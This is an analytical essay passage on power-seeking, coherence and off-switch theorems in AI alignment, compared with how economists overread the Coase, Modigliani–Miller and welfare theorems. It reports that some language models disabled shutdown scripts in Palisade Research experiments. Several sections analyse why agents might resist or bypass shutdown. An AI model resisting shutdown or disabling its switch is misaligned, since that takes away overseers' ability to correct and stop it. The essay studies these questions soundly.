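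Suppose the robot learned in training to choose the kitchen over the garage and never had to choose between any other places. Twelve of the 24 arrangements fit this behaviour, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in nine of them. If all twelve are equally likely, the probability that the robot avoids shutdown is still three-quarters. But suppose it also learned to choose shutdown over the kitchen. Only four arrangements now fit, one for each possible rank of the garden, and shutdown is best in three of them. If these four are equally likely, the probability falls to one-quarter. The conclusion depends on what the agent learned about shutdown in training and on which of the remaining goals it is likely to have.

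### How people restate the results

The wording of the result began to drift in the 2021 paper itself, which states it both carefully and loosely. Later writers added more versions of both kinds, and Clark's paper also contains both.

| Wording | What it keeps | What it drops or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, abstract: "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power" | "Most" and optimality; the same sentence limits the claim to certain environments | Does not explain how to count "most" |
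| Turner and colleagues, discussion: "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible" | Optimality | Drops the reward functions and adds a conflict with people |
| Turner and Tadepalli, on advanced AI: "for most settings of the reward function" training will produce power-seeking | "Most"; they label the claim as speculation | Adds that different rewards would train different goals into an agent |
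| Clark, on the 2021 theorem: "most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not literally all" | "Most" and the condition on the environment | Nothing important, since Clark also mentions optimality |
| Clark, introduction: "measurable, predictable, and in some cases emergent properties of current systems" | None of the hypotheses | Applies the claim to current systems, for power-seeking and several other problems together |
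| Thorstad: "agents will tend to avoid 1-cycles" | The idea of a tendency | Turns a result about any one such state into a result about all of them |

Critics can overstate a theorem too, as Thorstad's version does. A 1-cycle is a state in which an agent can stay forever. All four of the robot's destinations are 1-cycles, so it always ends up in one. The theorem implies only that, for any given 1-cycle, the robot ends up in a different one under most arrangements. Thorstad also writes that "it takes a very particular reward function" to make an agent shut down, but in the example the robot shuts down under a quarter of the arrangements.

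Some writers make similar claims without relying on a theorem. A standard AI textbook, quoted by Clark, says that a chess machine's attempts to blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computers would be "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". This includes the important condition that the machine has only one goal, but not that it is able to do such things. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI risk, quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), calls power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". The report adds that agents with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain power, "other things equal". That qualification matters because an incentive can be too weak to affect what an agent does.

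Turner and colleagues warned that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". But they expected their main conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies. In a post announcing the 2021 results, Turner wrote that the theory was beginning to explain "why alignment is so hard by default".

### Turner's reassessment

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of that post calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", though he still considered it beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims. His main reason was that the post misrepresented what rewards do. In training, a reward usually adjusts the network's parameters, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The network doesn't have to adopt the reward as its goal. He added a similar warning to his post about reward functions that depend on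 a few features.

Turner also came to think that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI, as another researcher, Richard Ngo, had told him years earlier. Ngo's example was the arrangement of human neurons that would produce the most descendants. People with such brains would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, but we can't learn from this how actual people behave. Turner replied at the time that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, like a physicist's spherical cow. Ngo answered that some simplified models worsen people's understanding of a subject, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had been "a serious error".

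Turner still likes the 2021 paper, to which he has added disclaimers, and thinks it was well written within its scope. He prefers the 2022 paper because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training methods. He also thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make plans to achieve goals of their own, such as producing as many diamonds as possible. This leaves uncertainty about what goals training gives an agent, which the theorems don't address.

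### Thorstad's objections

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad raised five challenges to the idea that the theorems support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Such an outcome would require agents that want power enough to take it from everyone else.

He calls one of them premise shifting, because the theorems prove something other than what the argument needs. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without disempowering anyone. Power as they define it is also harmless in itself. For example, an agent that wants to save whales has more power when it is better able to save them.

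Thorstad's "wise fool" problem is that the models describe agents supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to think about whether they should. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers a wider range of decision rules, but Thorstad doubts that it covers agents that reason about what to do in more sophisticated ways. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI (designer neutrality) and that the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation (amorality).

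The remaining challenge, threat durability, is that a small change to the environment might remove the danger. Suppose designers replace the robot's single shutdown state with nine harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where it can only count sheep. The robot can move freely among the nine but can never leave them. It now has 12 possible end states, and one of the harmless nine has the highest reward in three-quarters of all arrangements. By the same counting argument, most goals now favour entering Dreamland.

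Turner could accept this conclusion, but then designers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. Or he could answer that a clever agent would regard all nine states as practically the same as being shut down. In that case, we can't learn much about what a clever agent will do by counting states, and the original argument is no longer convincing.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reduces the list to three challenges. He keeps premise shifting and threat durability, and adds one that draws on his earlier points about designers and morality. The new challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. The number of rearrangements that would lead it to seek power is therefore relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with a different arrangement.

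He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. He values helping her most. Of the 24 ways to assign his four values to these options, 18 favour a crime, the same proportion as for the robot. Nobody would conclude that he has a 75 percent chance of committing one, or that he was lucky to have the values he has.

This objection is convincing against anyone who treats the count as a probability, but it does not show that AI systems will have good values. How easily training could produce bad values is an empirical question. Thorstad offers some evidence that producing them may be difficult. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That shows how the model answers a question about an obviously terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do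 in the middle of a long task, when the harm may be less obvious and nobody is asking. Thorstad himself concludes only that the arguments fail to establish the danger.

### Tarsney's weaker assumptions

Two other philosophers have asked what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to preserve those desires and to leave themselves more choices later. He did not find a similar bias towards survival, and Clark quotes his conclusion that we should not give "better than even odds" that such an agent will promote its own survival.

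Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea and tries to support it without the reinforcement learning framework. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of several outcomes. It can value these outcomes in any way and need not collect rewards before reaching one. He assumes that it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no pattern of values, and almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally.

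He then defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. For instance, if the robot could carry on now and still shut down later at no cost, carrying on would be at least as good as shutting down for every possible goal. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose that position and will even accept some risk to reach it.

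But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what such an agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other three prefers the first option, because the second leaves at least a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power.

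Tarsney concludes that the claim about power-seeking contains some truth but may often be of little use for prediction. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would help with almost any goal, so the agent would probably take the chance unless doing so required a large sacrifice or it could already expect a very good result. In a world with many powerful rivals, seeking power is riskier and achieves less, so the theorems would be less useful for prediction.

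Tarsney's weaker assumptions answer the complaint that earlier theorems applied only to special environments. They don't answer Thorstad's complaint about designers, since Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, power is at least partly a contest, but his theorems don't model that case.

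### Shutdown in trained models

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sometimes disabled the shutdown script and kept working, even when told to allow the shutdown. How often they did this depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so they may have been trying to finish the tasks rather than to survive. The power-seeking theorems did not predict how often this would happen, and the results don't confirm them, because nobody had shown that these models met the theorems' hypotheses. In August 2026 Clark still considered it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced models internally represent shutdown as a cost.

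## Where the economic history fits alignment theorems and where it does not

Turner and his co-authors published their power-seeking theorem in 2021, and by 2023 Turner had disowned his broader reading of it. The economic theorems went through similar stages, mostly more slowly.

| | Coase theorem | Modigliani–Miller theorem | Welfare theorems | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the result | Stigler, in 1966 | Modigliani and Miller numbered their propositions in 1958, and others added the names | Arrow used the labels "first" and "second" in 1963 | Turner and colleagues, through the title of their paper |
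| Hypothesis dropped | Costless transactions | No taxes, and profits that don't depend on financing | Complete markets without externalities | Optimal behaviour in a suitable environment |
| Who objected first | Black, in a letter about Coase's 1959 article | Durand, in 1959 | Wicksell, to Pareto's version | Ngo, in an online exchange with Turner |
| How long reassessment took | 22 years from Stigler's label to Coase's protest | 5 years to the tax correction, 30 to Miller's retrospective | 5 years from the proofs of 1951 to the theory of the second best, 35 to Greenwald and Stiglitz | Less than 2 years from publication to Turner's note |
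| What replaced the loose reading | A benchmark for studying why bargains fail | A list of reasons why debt matters | Theories of market failure and the second best | Questions about which goals training produces |

The times are rough because they depend on which publication counts as the reassessment. The word "replaced" is also too strong in some cases. Starr's textbook still used the second welfare theorem to argue against public housing in 1997, four decades after Lipsey and Lancaster.

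Coase, Barone, Modigliani and Miller, and Turner and his co-authors all warned against loose readings in the same works that presented their results. People overread all four results anyway, so a caveat published with a result evidently does little to prevent overreading.

Two other results widen the comparison beyond Turner's work. People cite one of them to warn about AI and the other to reassure.

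### Coherence theorems

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
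- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Writers on AI often cite this and related results for a looser claim, that any capable agent can be exploited unless it maximizes expected utility. They then argue that advanced AI will avoid being exploited, so it will maximize expected utility and will probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

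In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody had proved the looser claim, which he traced to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments do involve exploitation, through bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The closest candidate, the complete class theorem, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

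Thornley's counterexample needs only three options. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg, could swap it for its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make it prefer that option. But the extra dollar might not create a preference, in which case the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. No utility numbers fit these preferences, because B's number can't be higher or lower than either of the others and so would have to equal both, but A's number must be higher than A−'s.

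A trader could now offer the agent the album for its egg, and then offer the egg back for the album and a dollar. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with A− when it could have kept A. It can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may then take the album, but it will refuse the second swap. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. The rule blocks every scheme that exploits incomplete preferences in this way. Thornley also shows that an agent can always follow it without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

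Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 power-seeking paper, replied that theorems of this kind do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, and it can't lose money through a series of swaps that returns it to where it began. Then its preferences can't run in a circle. For example, if it would pay $1 to swap an apple for a banana and $1 to swap the banana for a cherry, it must demand at least $2 to go back to the apple. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circles falls far short of proving that the agent maximizes expected utility. As Shah noted, the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap.

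By the end of the exchange, they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah argued that every translation of a theorem into English loses some hypotheses, so omitting one is not in itself an error. He thought writers should mention the hypotheses their readers might reject, the most important here being that an AI system has goals at all.

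This is a sensible standard, and it applies to economics too. Stigler's sentence fails it, because costless transactions were exactly what his readers would have doubted. One passage that Thornley collected also fails, because it describes any entity whose preferences break the axioms as "susceptible to losing things that it values", which is false of the agent with the egg and the album.

Other replies defend completeness itself. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found the axiom reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that violates it. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses a more detailed argument, which treats a system with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each maximize their own utility. Suppose two members can each veto any change, and the next proposal is equally likely to raise the first member's utility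 by 10 and lower the second's by 1, or to do the reverse. Whoever stands to lose would veto it, so nothing would change. But if both agree beforehand not to veto it, each expects to gain 4.5. After enough such agreements, the committee behaves like a single agent with complete preferences.

This reasoning resembles that behind the Coase theorem. It assumes that the members can find such agreements, trust one another's reports and keep their promises. Those conditions may be easier to meet inside a single machine than between neighbours, but the reply doesn't prove that they hold. Whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences depends on how people build and train them.

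### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking the human, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth either +10 or −12 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth half of 10, or 5. If the human makes the wrong choice 30 percent of the time, the good action goes ahead in 35 percent of all cases and the bad one in 15 percent. Deferring is then worth 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7, still more than acting at once or shutting down. But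 a robot that is sure of +10 expects 7 from deferring to the same human and 10 from acting.

| Robot's belief | Human's errors | Act | Shut down | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −12, equal chances | None | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| +10 or −12, equal chances | 30% | −1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Certainly +10 | 30% | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The theorem covers the first row. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's belief as the probability that the action is good. With the payoffs above and a human who errs 30 percent of the time, the robot defers only if that probability is between about 34 and 74 percent. It bypasses the human if the probability is higher and shuts itself down if it is lower.

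Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed several of these limits. They wrote that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warned against simply making robots less certain. If the evidence justifies 90 percent confidence in the action, acting is worth 7.8, but a robot designed to be only 50 percent confident would defer to the fallible human, which is worth 5.94.

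Another limit is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch and then find out for itself whether the action is good, without losing any payoff, its expected payoff would be 5, compared with 1.7 from deferring to the fallible human. It would have a reason to disable the switch even though it is uncertain and wants only what the human wants.

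Stuart Russell, a co-author, described the result more simply to the public. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he said a theorem shows such a robot to be "provably beneficial to the human", though he added that this was a very simple example and a first step. One slide in his later set, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), has the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" beside a diagram of the game, with no hypotheses. Another slide lists ways in which real people are irrational.

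The main criticism came from Carey (2017), who asked in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what happens if the robot's designers make a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework that includes the off-switch game.) In his example, there are two equally likely cases. A bold action is worth 2 to the human in the first and −50 in the second, while a cautious action is worth 1 in both. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the bold action at +54 in the second case.

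The faulty robot is still uncertain about which case it is in, but it prefers the bold action in both, so no order from the human can change its mind. One time in twenty the human loses 50 as a result, or 2.5 on average. The human can never gain more than 2, so the human loses on average by playing. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot may ignore it, because the robot expects to gain nothing by obeying. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the cautious action and switch off a robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. Even then, the robot may find a way to avoid situations in which the command works.

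Carey accepted that the theorem holds if the robot's model is free of errors. But people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong, and for that purpose he called the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down even if the rest is faulty. Russell had told his TED audience that hard-wiring a robot to obey anyone who tries to switch it off would be "a terrible idea", and gave the example of a five-year-old in a self-driving car. Carey's module could address this concern by taking orders only from the system's operators, but Carey had no satisfactory way to keep a faulty robot from working around it.

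Researchers have since relaxed the hypotheses, much as economists did with Modigliani and Miller's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the perfect human with a fallible one. In that model the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines how much a robot can learn by watching people. Suppose a person can get coffee only in the kitchen but can get tea equally well there or from a trolley. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person walk to the kitchen, it should put the chance that they want coffee at only two-thirds, even if the person is perfectly rational.

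### How far the likenesses go

Economists and AI researchers both argue over terms whose meanings can be widened, but the terms appear in different parts of the theorems. "Transaction costs" is in the hypotheses of the Coase theorem, so when defenders widen the term, the theorem covers fewer real cases and becomes harder to refute. "Power" is in the conclusion of the power-seeking theorems, so a wider meaning makes them appear to prove more. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI might disempower humanity, and that Turner's definition of power matches none of them. "Beneficial" in Russell's slides is also in a conclusion. When reading a Coasean argument, it helps to ask what counts as a transaction cost. For these AI theorems, it is more useful to write out the conclusion with its definitions in full and see whether it is still alarming or comforting.

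Much of the overstatement in the economic history came from people restating someone else's theorem. Stigler reworded Coase, and textbook writers then reworded Stigler. By Medema's account, most textbooks that covered the theorem in the 1970s allowed transaction costs to be low rather than zero, probably because the writers wanted something students could apply to real pollution. The coherence theorems fit this pattern, since von Neumann and Morgenstern made no claims about AI. The other two cases fit less well, because Russell and Turner each shortened their own theorems. In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. The closest counterparts to Russell and Turner in economics are Modigliani and Miller, whose own style may have encouraged readers to overstate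 their results.

Critics sometimes attribute overreadings to people who never published them, as Medema found with the Coase theorem and large-scale pollution. The evidence of overreading is better in AI because much of the debate took place online. Thornley's appendix quotes more than twenty passages. Shah thought Thornley had read them uncharitably, but readers can check the passages themselves.

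Economists tried dozens of times to disprove the Coase theorem, partly because Coase had never written out a theorem with a fixed list of hypotheses. By contrast, Carey and Thorstad accept the AI theorems they discuss and dispute what follows from them, as Thornley does with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their approach has probably spared AI researchers some of the confusion that surrounded Coase.

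### Where the comparison breaks down

People mostly cited the economic theorems as reassurance that markets are efficient, that neighbours can settle their disputes, and that a company's debts do not affect its value. But Lange used the equations of competition to defend socialist planning, and Admati and her colleagues used the Modigliani–Miller theorem to argue for stricter bank regulation. Among the alignment theorems, the off-switch theorem is also reassuring, but the coherence and power-seeking theorems serve mainly as warnings.

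People who read too much into a reassuring theorem may neglect a real danger. If they read too much into a warning, they may spend money on an imaginary danger or give up a useful technology. Thorstad worries about the second mistake. He cites the British government's 2023 international summit on AI risks as a sign of policy interest and asks for equally strong arguments, though he does not show that the organizers relied on any theorem. Even when a warning's hypotheses fail, the danger may still exist. Turner's retraction removed one reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown, but it gave no reason to expect them to accept it.

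Economists also had real cases to measure. Warner added up the legal bills of bankrupt railroads, and Wolfers counted divorces before and after a change in the law. AI researchers can test current models, as Palisade Research did in its shutdown experiments, but the systems that cause most concern would be far more capable than people and do not exist yet. Nobody can measure how far such systems depart from a theorem's hypotheses, and results from current models may not apply to them.

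AI developers, however, can try to make a theorem's hypotheses true. They might design a robot to be uncertain about what people want, or to have incomplete preferences. Governments have done something similar on a smaller scale, for instance by creating property rights in pollution that companies could trade. Carey's worry still applies, because a developer has to verify that the finished system has the intended property.

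AI systems can now produce new proofs in a form that a computer checks line by line. This removes doubt about whether a conclusion follows, and it would have helped in some of the historical cases. A proof checker would have rejected Modigliani and Miller's 1958 tax formula, which contradicted their own hypothesis about risk classes. The Coase theorem's defenders would also have had to choose one definition of transaction costs.

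But checking a proof doesn't show that its hypotheses are true of anything, and readers can still miss a hypothesis. Shah's small theorem doesn't list completeness as an assumption, but builds it into the definition of the agent as something that assigns a price to every swap. A computer would accept the theorem, and someone could read every line without noticing that it excludes the agent with the egg and the album. If proofs also become easy to produce, people will have many more theorems to cite, and checking their hypotheses will take up a larger share of the work.

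### What the precedents make likely

If the AI theorems follow the economic pattern, researchers will continue to accept the proofs but will dispute the hypotheses and definitions. This shift had already begun in 2022, when *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxed the hypotheses of the 2021 theorem. The debate over coherence will probably become one about which training methods produce complete preferences.

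The off-switch theorem seems the most likely to need a more modest reading. Like Feldman's heading "Laissez-Faire Leads to the Common Good", the phrase "Robot is provably beneficial" omits the hypotheses and overstates the conclusion. Economists eventually drew from the Modigliani–Miller theorem a list of reasons why debt matters. Designers may similarly draw from the off-switch theorem a list of factors that affect whether it is worthwhile for a robot to defer to people, including how often people err, what else the robot can learn from, and how likely its model is to contain mistakes. The economic precedents also suggest that people will keep repeating the short versions of alignment theorems in introductions and talks long after specialists have abandoned them.

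These predictions rest on weak evidence. The Coase, Modigliani–Miller and welfare theorems are the obvious choices for anyone looking for famous theorems that people overstated and later reread. Such a search could find three examples whether this history is typical of famous theorems or very rare, so the examples provide almost no evidence about how common it is. If someone with no initial idea how common it is had drawn the three at random, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of the same history for a fourth at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

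The three cases also overlap. Blaug considered the Coase theorem a disguised version of the first welfare theorem, and Medema suggests that it could be a special case of the invisible hand. All three theorems come from one discipline and roughly the same decades. They are better evidence of how later writers can drop a theorem's hypotheses than of how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, a historian could take every named theorem in an old economics textbook, including the uncontroversial ones, and trace how later writers used each.
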